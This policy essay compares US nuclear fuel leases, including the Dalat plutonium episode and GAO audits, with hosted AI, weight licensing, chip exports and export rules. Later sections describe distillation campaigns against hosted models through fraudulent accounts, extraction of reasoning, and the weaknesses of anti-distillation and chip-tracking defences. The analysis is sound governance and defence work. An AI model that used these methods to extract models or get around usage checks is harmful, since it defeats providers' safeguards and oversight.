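In the spring of 1975, as North Vietnamese forces advanced, the reactor's director went to the American embassy in Saigon to remind officials what was stored at the reactor. The reminder caused panic, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *DOE reveals Vietnam plutonium mistake* (1997). On 24 March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered the fuel removed.

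Two American engineers, Wally Hendrickson and John Horan, volunteered to remove the fuel. If they could not, they were to cover the core with concrete, and if that failed, to blow it up. A retired army officer told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that he had calculated how much explosive this would take. Defence officials then advised against blowing up the core because the explosion would spread radioactivity and give the communists a propaganda victory. NHK's 2015 report on the engineers was reprinted in *Chuyện ít ai biết đến lò nguyên tử hạt nhân* (2016).

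The ambassador, Graham Martin, would not let the mission go ahead unless the return flight could carry refugees, and the Pentagon took 90 minutes to agree. At the reactor, the team lifted the rods out one at a time with a hook, working in short shifts behind a protective wall. They finished at 2 a.m. on 31 March, and the fuel left by plane that day. Dalat fell two days later according to NHK, or within hours according to other accounts.

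They brought back the wrong container. It held polonium, which is no use as bomb material, and the 80 grams of plutonium, about 1 per cent of a significant quantity, stayed in Dalat. Nobody checked the container until 1979. Officials then did not follow up the discovery or properly notify the IAEA, according to The Seattle Times' *U.S. Lost Plutonium In Vietnam* (1997). The Department of Energy found the records in 1996 and told the Vietnamese government, which cooperated. The plutonium was probably still at the reactor.

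The mission succeeded because the South Vietnamese staff cooperated, an American plane could land, and the reactor was small. Even under those conditions, part of it failed because of a bad label. Removing the fuel also did not permanently stop Vietnam from running the reactor. It restarted in 1983 with fuel enriched to 36 per cent, and in 2012 Russia agreed to take the spent fuel back, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Vietnam to return spent fuel of research reactor in Dalat to Russia* (2012). The American fuel had probably been enriched to just under 20 per cent, like the fuel for the same type of reactor in Kinshasa.

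### What the auditors found

A supplier can use its rights only if it knows where its material is. In the mid-1970s GAO found that the United States had financed nuclear exports through loans, gifts, leases and deferred payment, and that no single agency kept financial information on all of them.

In 1992 Congress asked for a report within 90 days on the location and use of American highly enriched uranium abroad. The NRC estimated the total at 17,500 kg. GAO's 2011 review found that the NRC had verified the location of 1,160 kg, less than 7 per cent. American and foreign figures agreed in 22 cases and disagreed in six. In another eight, the partner did not reply in time. The NRC wrote that it was working to resolve the differences, but officials knew of no later report.

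Much of the other 16,340 kg was in Europe, where Euratom and the IAEA had inspectors, so it was not necessarily missing. The NRC thought a full check would take several more months, but nobody did one in the next eighteen years. Plutonium was just as hard to trace. In 1995 American officials expected reactor operators in Europe and Japan to separate 250 tons of it from American-supplied fuel over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would not be able to identify which European countries or plants had it.

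IAEA inspections did not solve this problem. Inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material but do not track which supplier's conditions apply to the material. The IAEA also keeps its findings confidential unless the countries concerned agree to share them.

Most American agreements allow the United States to ask for an inventory, but it compared records every year with only five partners. The comparison for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom, which then had 27 member countries, was a single page. Australia, a major uranium exporter, compares records every year with all its partners.

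The agreements were weaker on security. They required partners to protect American material but did not give American officials a right to go and look. When partners allowed visits, the results were poor:

| American security visits, 1994–2010 | Number |
|---|---|
| Site met IAEA guidelines | 27 |
| Site did not meet them | 21 |
| Result unknown | 7 |
| Total | 55 |

In 13 of the 21 failures, a team took at least five years to return. The United States also aimed to visit every country with a large amount of its weapon-usable material once every five years. It met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21 others.

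Energy Department officials argued that the best measure was whether anyone had stolen American material, and that nobody had done so at a foreign site since two low-enriched rods disappeared in the 1970s. They did not name the country, but the description fits Kinshasa. GAO was not persuaded, and its doubt was reasonable because an agency without an inventory might not notice a theft.

The agencies opposed most of the recommendations. They considered a full inventory impractical and unnecessary, and thought that demanding access rights could damage sensitive relationships. Their stronger argument was that the agreements bind both sides, so if Australia had to report on its few sites with American material, the United States would have to report on hundreds with Australian material. This is a good reason not to track every kilogram of power-reactor fuel, but a much less convincing reason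 not to track HEU and separated plutonium, which are at far fewer sites.

Little had improved by 2015, when GAO reported that the agencies still had no inventory of American plutonium abroad. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reports that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years, although the sites held over 3,500 kg of American HEU. The Energy Department cited political problems, including access.

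### Whether title would have helped

The argument against relying on legal title to the fuel is that the owner still needs the host government to hand it over, as with the Japanese and Dutch leases. GAO found that American efforts to bring material home also depended on host governments, and for nine years one government turned down American help with security at a research reactor.

Suppliers and inspectors have also removed material they did not own. In 1994 the United States removed about 600 kg of HEU that Kazakhstan had inherited from the Soviet Union, and gave Kazakhstan money and aid in return. After Iraq's military defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its weapon-usable material, and the IAEA removed HEU that France and the Soviet Union had supplied.

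But an owner can ask for its fuel back even if the customer hasn't breached the agreement. A supplier might want to do so for many reasons less extreme than the two cases in section 123, including a revolution, a civil war or a reactor's permanent shutdown. Tehran, Kinshasa and Dalat were all cases of this kind.

The yearly charge under a lease also gave the AEC a reason to keep records. Modern agreements let the United States ask its partners for inventories, but no payment depends on them, and it has not asked most partners regularly. Australia's practice shows that the United States could do so without owning the fuel.

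Keeping legal title to the fuel is probably most useful to a supplier when a friendly government is collapsing. The officials who could approve a sale may have fled, and a successor government may later claim that the supplier stole national property. A supplier that still owns the fuel needs help reaching it but does not have to buy it first. The American removal of fuel from Dalat fits this argument if the fuel was leased, although South Vietnam would very likely have let the Americans take it even if they had not owned it.

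Holding title to the fuel saves little money in these cases. The Congo's whole 1971 batch was worth about $32,000, far less than the cost of flying it out. Recovery also requires an accurate inventory, a place to put the material and people ready to collect it, and these requirements are harder to meet. The United States lacked at least one of them at Dalat and Tarapur.

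## Hosted AI services, transferred weights and exported chips compared with fuel leases

A country that wanted a research reactor in the 1950s needed uranium on its own territory, because a reactor's neutrons could not be supplied from abroad. AI developers, however, can run a model in one country for users in another, or they can hand over the model's weights. Companies can also export the chips that models run on, if their governments allow it. These arrangements differ greatly in what the recipient holds and in what the supplier can do about it later.

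### One request to a hosted service

Suppose an engineer at a Kenyan water company wants help with a faulty pump-control program and sends it to a model hosted in the United States. The request carries a key that identifies the company's account. The provider's computers check whether the account is open and paid for, which models it may use, and how much it has used that day. If the provider has cancelled the key, the request fails and the company has lost access.

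Software then breaks the text into tokens, the short pieces that a model works with. The provider can scan this input for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon, and refuse to process it. The provider can also add instructions that the engineer does not see.

The model runs on chips in the provider's data centre, which hold the weights and produce the answer one token at a time. The engineer's computer receives only the answer. The provider chooses which version of the model to run, how long an answer can be and how many requests one account can make at once. It can withdraw a capability or replace the whole model overnight. Another filter can check the answer while the model generates it and stop it before it leaves the data centre. Once the answer reaches Kenya, the provider cannot take it back.

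The provider can log each request and answer. It can sometimes use the logs to detect misuse that no single request would reveal, such as twenty accounts each asking for one step of the same forbidden procedure. But customers with confidential data may want the provider to delete its logs quickly, which leaves less evidence of misuse.

Finally, the provider counts the tokens and bills the account. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token question and a 500-token answer would cost 3.5 cents. The provider measures each request on its own machines, whereas the AEC relied on the operator's records for what happened to leased fuel between delivery and return.

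An AI agent that repairs the program by itself may send hundreds of requests like this one. The provider can stop the work between any two of them.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this way of sharing AI its name. The leading example at the time was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outside developers could build products on only with the company's approval. Shevlane wanted AI developers to control who could use a model and for what purpose, and to prevent users from altering the model or rebuilding it without those limits. Hosting makes both easier, since the user has no copy to alter. The checks are far from perfect, because users can lie about their purpose and filters miss some misuse. But a provider that discovers a mistake can correct it for every later request.

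### Five arrangements

A supplier can share AI in at least five ways:

- Hosting at home: the provider runs the model in its own country, as in the Kenyan example.
- Hosting abroad: the provider runs the model in a data centre in the recipient's country but keeps control of the machines and the weights.
- Licensed weights: the developer gives the weights to an approved company or public agency abroad, which runs the model for local users under agreed conditions.
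- Open weights: the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.
- Exported chips: a manufacturer sells the hardware, and the buyer decides what to run on it, within the limits of export law.

A country can combine hosted services, transferred weights and exported chips, for example by running open weights on imported chips. The table compares each with the kind of fuel lease the AEC was signing by the end of 1960.

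| | Fuel lease | Hosting at home | Hosting abroad | Licensed weights | Open weights | Exported chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | User | Provider | Provider, on foreign soil | Licensed operator | Anyone | Buyer |
| Ownership | US government | Provider | Provider | Developer, under the licence | Developer may keep some legal rights | Buyer |
| Limits on quantity | Weight and enrichment of the uranium | Requests or tokens per account | Requests, and chips on site | Licence terms and the operator's chips | Only the user's computing power | Number and speed of chips |
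| Inspection | Records and visits | Provider's own logs | Provider's logs and site checks | Audits of the operator | None | Counts, audits, perhaps location checks |
| By-products | Plutonium, which goes back in the spent fuel | Answers | Answers | Answers and altered models | Answers and altered models | Any model the buyer trains |
| Recall | Due on a fixed date, if the user cooperates | Not needed | Provider erases the weights or withholds the keys | Nobody can verify it | Impossible | Needs the buyer's cooperation |
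| Cut-off | No new fuel; fuel in the reactor still works | Immediate | Immediate, if security holds | Ends updates and support | Ends new versions only | Ends new chips and support |

### Hosting as exported electricity

A fuel lease gave the user physical possession of the uranium, whereas a country that hosts an AI model at home does not hand over the weights. Hosting is closer to running a reactor at home and selling its electricity over a cable. A neighbouring country could buy all the electricity without receiving any uranium or plutonium, so the seller would not need a return date, foreign inspections or a title clause.

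The comparison between electricity and a model's answers has limits. Every kilowatt-hour is alike, and the seller has little reason to care what the neighbour does with it. A model's answer can be dangerous in itself, which is why providers filter and log what they supply. An answer can also stay useful long after it is delivered, whereas electricity is used up at once. The water company, for example, can run its repaired pump program for years.

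If the provider closed the account, the company would keep that program, its other saved answers, its own data and the software it had built around the service. It might also have used the answers to train a smaller model, a process called distillation. But it could not get new answers from the original model. The operator of a large power reactor would have more time. If the supplier stopped deliveries just after a refuelling, the reactor could typically run normally for another year and a half.

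Some providers host abroad because customers need faster responses or because local law requires data to stay in the country. The weights are then inside another state's borders, as the leased uranium at Petten was, and the local police can enter the building. The provider has to rely on technical protection, such as encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in its own country. It can also use chips with secure enclaves, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes as making models harder to steal.

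If that protection works, the provider can end the arrangement by withholding the keys. The host country then keeps the building, the power supply and perhaps some chips that it can use for other models. If the protection fails, it also keeps the model. The AEC had no equivalent way to make uranium in the Netherlands unusable from Washington.

### Why nobody can verify the return of weights

An operator with licensed weights is in much the same position as a country that leased fuel. Each holds something valuable that belongs to someone else, and has promised to submit to checks and not to pass it on. The two cases differ when the arrangement ends. If a country had leased 6 kg of U-235 and its reactor had burned 1 kg, the other 5 kg still existed, and the AEC could measure how much came back. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so an operator can delete one copy in front of an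 inspector and secretly keep another without causing a shortage.

Copying is also quick. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta, consists of about 405 billion numbers. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 405 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could send them anywhere in under an hour, while a cask of spent fuel shipped from Japan spends weeks at sea.

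While the licence lasts, auditors can make secret copying harder by monitoring network traffic and limiting access to the machines. After it ends, no audit can rule out a remaining copy. A developer could supply the weights only inside sealed hardware that never reveals them, but the operator would not really hold the weights, and the arrangement would amount to hosting abroad.

The day after a developer ends the licence, an honest operator still has its staff, chips and customers' data but no model, while a dishonest one also has a working model and any versions it has adapted. Both lose the developer's updates and future models. This loss may matter little in the first week but a great deal after a year if newer models are much better.

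The 20 per cent limit on enrichment made uranium safer to share while leaving it useful in a reactor. Shevlane argued that developers cannot find a similar compromise by withholding part of a model. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive replies, by publishing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot.

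The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and stop releasing new versions, but existing copies keep working as before. Solaiman and colleagues count this stability among the advantages for users, who can also alter the model as they like and keep their data private. For the same reasons, the developer cannot see or stop misuse. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer often does not know who the users are.

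Users still need computing power. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes 8 to 12 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on how precisely the user stores the weights and how long the inputs are. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers and electricity. A user can rent chips instead, but the company that owns them can end the rental. Small models avoid this problem, and some versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 can run on a personal computer.

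### Chips that outlast the supply agreement

Chips resemble nuclear material more closely than weights do because they are physical objects that a government can count and that nobody can copy like a file. But chips do not get used up as reactor fuel does, so heavy water is a better comparison. India's CIRUS reactor could use its heavy water for years without another delivery.

If the supplier stopped selling chips to a country, nearly all the chips already there would still work the next day. Their owners would lose access to new hardware, replacements and the manufacturer's support. Over several years, some chips would fail and the rest would fall behind newer models. A cut-off therefore limits how fast a country can expand its computing power more than what it can do immediately.

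Belfield proposes tracking exported chips through a registry and random inspections. The registry would give each chip an identity number and record who was responsible for it, so the last registered holder would be answerable if it disappeared. Training a leading model takes so many chips that inspectors checking a random sample would probably detect a large diversion. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Random checks would be much less likely to catch the loss of a dozen, which is enough to run that model.

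A chip could also help to prove where it is. An inspector's computer would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. If that computer was in Europe, a chip diverted from Europe to China should reply tens of milliseconds late, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. This delay is much longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, and so easier to detect.

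Remote enforcement, as Belfield calls it, is the proposal closest to a lease. A special processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed electronic certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. This would be more powerful than the return date in a fuel lease, since the supplier would not need the host government's help. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism in before export, so it could not affect ordinary chips already sold. Someone who broke the mechanism might free thousands of chips from control at once, and a thief with the signing keys might be able to switch them off. Buyers would also know that the chips they had paid for worked only as long as a foreign government allowed it.

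### The case against nuclear comparisons

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are misleading. AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology's most important political use is the bomb. Governments can restrict plutonium and enriched uranium because these materials are scarce, but anyone can copy technical knowledge or a trained model. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the advantage from AI grows gradually as the technology improves.

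The article describes computing power as the nearest thing AI has to uranium, but argues that governments probably can't control it for long. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and says Chinese companies may eventually make comparable chips themselves. It suggests drawing lessons instead from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries already have.

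The argument about copying is correct, so a return clause for weights would be close to worthless. AI also has too many uses for anyone to give a figure like the IAEA's significant quantities, which the agency can set because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs. Governments have used training computation as a substitute, partly because, as Belfield explains, they often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. But improved methods can get more out of the same computation, so a limit that is sensible one year may be too loose the next.

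The other objections apply better to bombs than to reactor fuel. Fuel was a commercial product with civilian uses, and its danger also depended on the enrichment and the quantity. The American monopoly on enrichment was temporary too. Belfield considers the supply of AI chips more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument that governments can restrict new chips, at least for now. But it is little evidence that they can find chips that have already left the factory, and smuggling is a reason to doubt that they can.

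A comparison can also be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. Each term in a fuel lease served a purpose, and one can ask what would serve the same purpose for AI. The provider's logs are a good equivalent of the reactor's operating records. Returning a chip is a good equivalent of returning spent fuel, but there is no equivalent for a set of weights. This reasoning supports borrowing individual terms, but it does not justify copying a whole institution such as the IAEA, whose inspectors depend on having a material to measure.

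### Proposals for sharing advanced AI

Shevlane's proposal gave developers a lot of power by letting them decide who could use their models. Shevlane acknowledged this criticism and suggested that governments could regulate these decisions or that developers could let someone else make them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international body that could take on part of this role. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to advanced AI, or pay for its development, and pass it on to countries that would otherwise go without. The paper cites as one precedent the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply fails. Members could be required to accept rules for AI, such as stricter regulation or limits on military use, much as countries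 that received American fuel had to accept safeguards.

Ho and colleagues recognise that the Collaborative would have to spread the technology to share its benefits. A model good enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be open to serious misuse itself, so they thought the Collaborative would need strict security, especially limits on where its weights could go. The fuel bank has an easier task because it supplies only low-enriched uranium.

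*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compares a wider range of options. Countries with advanced AI could share the means of developing it, such as chips, data and training for engineers. They could also share access to finished systems or the money that AI earns. The best option depends on the purpose. A government that wants cheaper medical advice for its citizens may be content with a hosted service, while one that wants to build its own AI industry needs chips and skilled people.

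Dennis and colleagues note that a supplier of cloud computing (remote use of its machines) can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. This helps the supplier match computing power to a project and avoids large hardware purchases in poor countries. But it also creates a risk, which they discuss elsewhere in their report, that powerful countries will use AI sharing to pressure weaker ones. A country that owns its chips is harder to pressure this way, at least until it needs new ones.

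Hosted access can also be too expensive or unavailable. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That came to $240 a year, or 21 per cent of $1,145, the upper limit on average income for a low-income country. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. American help with the cost was small. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI technology in low- and middle-income countries, enough to buy about 320 H100 chips at $25,000 each.

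Belfield's proposal comes closest to the fuel programme. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build a large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train advanced models on it. Allies could use the models through a central hosted service, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the models and offer them to local users. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international agency would monitor the operators for copying and dangerous changes to the models, as the IAEA monitors for diverted uranium.

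The comparison correctly separates central production from local use, but it makes the transfer sound safer than it is. A country needs an enrichment plant to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material. A developer can try to remove a model's dangerous abilities before sending it out, but the operator may be able to restore them through fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Solaiman and colleagues' figures put the memory needed to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, the capacity of 41 H100s. Those would cost about $1 million, and there are cheaper methods. Power stations also use up their fuel and need more, whereas an operator with a good model may not need the supplier again for some time.

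Each additional operator also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable governments. Central hosting would leave fewer sites to protect. Belfield expects some allies would still want the weights, partly because running the model locally could be faster and more efficient.

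### American export rules since January 2025

The United States has kept its controls on chips and dropped a planned control on weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and required licences to export the weights of some of the most advanced models. It did not restrict weights that developers had already published.

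Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Two months later, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications.

The formal repeal took another eighteen months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which it describes as having "never been enforced". It also removes the export category for model weights, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). American developers can therefore choose more freely between hosting a model for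 foreign users and sending them the weights, although other export and sanctions laws still apply.

The new rule deals mainly with remote use of chips. A company based in China could get around limits on chip imports by renting computing power in a third country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

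The licence requirement applies when the chips' combined "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with, exceeds 12 million points. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. That is less than 5 per cent of the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3, but enough to run about 60 copies of the finished model. The limit therefore restricts training leading models much more than using them, which fits the bureau's stated concern about training. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

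Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This makes it easier for an American provider than for a Malaysian company to build a data centre in Malaysia, which favours hosting abroad over selling chips to local owners.

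Some of these conditions still apply after a chip is sold. If a data centre bought chips for permitted customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, that change can require a licence, even if the chips have since changed owners. This resembles the consent rights in American nuclear agreements, which also applied to material the United States no longer owned.

The government has no easy way to get the chips back. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The bureau may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten the licensing of chips sent there. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals could be challenged. Companies can comment on the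 rule until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main issues.

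## What users can keep from a hosted AI service

Any customer that loses its account keeps its saved answers, including translations, product designs and research notes, just as the Kenyan water company keeps its repaired pump program. Its staff also keep what they have learned. An engineer who has watched a model repair fifty programs may be able to repair the next one alone.

A country that returned its research reactor's spent leased fuel gave up the plutonium in it but kept the medical isotopes, the experimental results and the trained operators. The United States had no wish to take those back.

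Nobody can separate the benefit of a hosted model's answers from the sensitive by-product, because both are the same text. When a model corrects a program for a water company, the corrected program fixes the company's problem and is also a training example for anyone building a rival model. One example is worth almost nothing, but millions can be worth a great deal.

Some outputs help a rival without becoming training data. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build its own infrastructure for developing models and to advance its research on model design. Banning thousands of Alibaba's accounts did not undo this work.

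### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a collection of prompts, such as programming problems, to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer then trains a second model (the student) by adjusting its weights until it tends to give similar answers. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also gets better at problems outside the collection. The developer can train the student further by giving it new tasks and having the teacher grade its attempts.

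Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation is controversial when a company does it to someone else's model without permission, often in breach of the terms of use.

According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), anyone who tries to train a model on a hosted service's outputs faces two limits: the total number of requests they can make and the number of different prompts they have. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds the computing power available for training. The need for reprocessing similarly limited the use of spent fuel, but a company can rent chips much more easily than a country can build a reprocessing plant.

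### How much carries over

In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), researchers trained a student model with 8 billion parameters on 37 worked examples from a stronger teacher model, then tested it on 44 tasks unlike those in its training. The teacher solved 20. The student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half as many. Over the two runs it solved 14 different tasks, equal to 70 per cent of the teacher's total, though the teacher had only one try. The student probably had some of this ability already, so it may have learned less from the 37 examples than these figures suggest.

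The student could not make use of unlimited reasoning. On 18 harder tasks, it passed 44 per cent when the researchers capped its reasoning at 1,500 characters, 17 per cent when they capped it at 3,000, and 6 per cent with no reasoning.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that distillation depends heavily on the student model. With the same 8-billion-parameter teacher, a measure of how far the teacher's examples conflicted with the student's own learning fell from 0.99 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student to 0.23 for a 4-billion-parameter one. These models are all small, but the result suggests that a company with a good model of its own gains more from distillation than one with a weak model.

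When a user trains a "student" model on the outputs of a hosted "teacher" model, the teacher's reasoning can matter more than its final answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of making outputs less useful for training, each on three benchmarks. In 26 of the 27 cases, the student kept at least 93 per cent of the score it reached without the defence. In the other case, removing the teacher's reasoning cut the student's score on a maths test to 46 per cent of what it had been. Removing the reasoning made little difference on the other two benchmarks, one of which tested programming. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, and nobody tried to get around the defences.

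OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, did find an effect in programming and defensive security work. Student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The two results may differ because OpenAI's student models also had some reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with rewards for success), or because security work takes more steps than a short programming test.

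A model distilled from saved exchanges with a hosted service does not reliably pick up the service's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the saved exchanges contained little about either subject. The distilled model can therefore be more dangerous than the service, just as the plutonium produced in a reactor is better bomb material than the low-enriched uranium that went in.

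### Millions of exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its September report gave much larger numbers and named more companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
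|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was the most intense. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot's exchanges were spread over the full three months.

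The counts also include exchanges that were not new training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work, though they saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But the counts leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect or could not trace to a company.

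Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the chip export controls that distillation weakens, so it has an interest in how people read its figures. But the US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. The three agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

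Some of the outputs have gone to military research. Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patent applications by Chinese researchers and found that several military-linked institutions had collected outputs from American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

### The dispute over how much distillation matters

The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". The companies have a motive, since distillation is a cheap way to make up for a large gap in computing spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

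Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, arguing that distillation can bring large gains where a company has little training data of its own, but that the benefits are very uneven. It considers most distillation fairly benign, such as using a model to process and refine existing data. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice ends and wrongdoing begins.

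An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models made by unauthorised distillation can appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

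If a distilled model can outperform the American models at some tasks, its developer must have added something of its own. This fits the evidence that the results of distillation depend on the student model as well as the teacher. Distillation probably saves capable companies a lot of time and money, but it is unlikely to explain all of their progress.

China's response has been partly political. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-weight models. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

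### What the defences cost honest users

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies had to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Usage limits, for example, can restrict both misuse and honest work. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A daily limit of 100 per account would have cut that traffic by almost nine-tenths, but an honest customer's AI agent can need several hundred requests for one job.

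Anthropic sets stricter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning, and bans some of them, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but a company that sends a million requests a month could still have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Since September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so an honest customer may pay for an answer it never receives.

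Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. These checks are a minor inconvenience for most people, but a student without the right documents or a researcher with a good reason to stay anonymous could lose access.

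Contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs do not affect most customers, because few of them want to train a model. The terms stop an honest company from making a small, cheap substitute for a service it pays for, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. The Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts it had bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale considers this trade harder to stop than direct extraction. The owner of leased uranium, by contrast, could have claimed it from a third party.

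Detailed reasoning is often the most useful training material, and withholding it keeps users from copying it. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to check what an AI agent is doing. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and if customers can't see it, the agent may do something destructive before anyone notices.

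Researchers have also tried altering a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that stronger versions of its defence could make the teacher model less accurate or less fluent for all users. Such defences may be easy to overcome. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), student models whose training adapted to the defence scored about 8 to 12 percentage points higher than those whose training did not.

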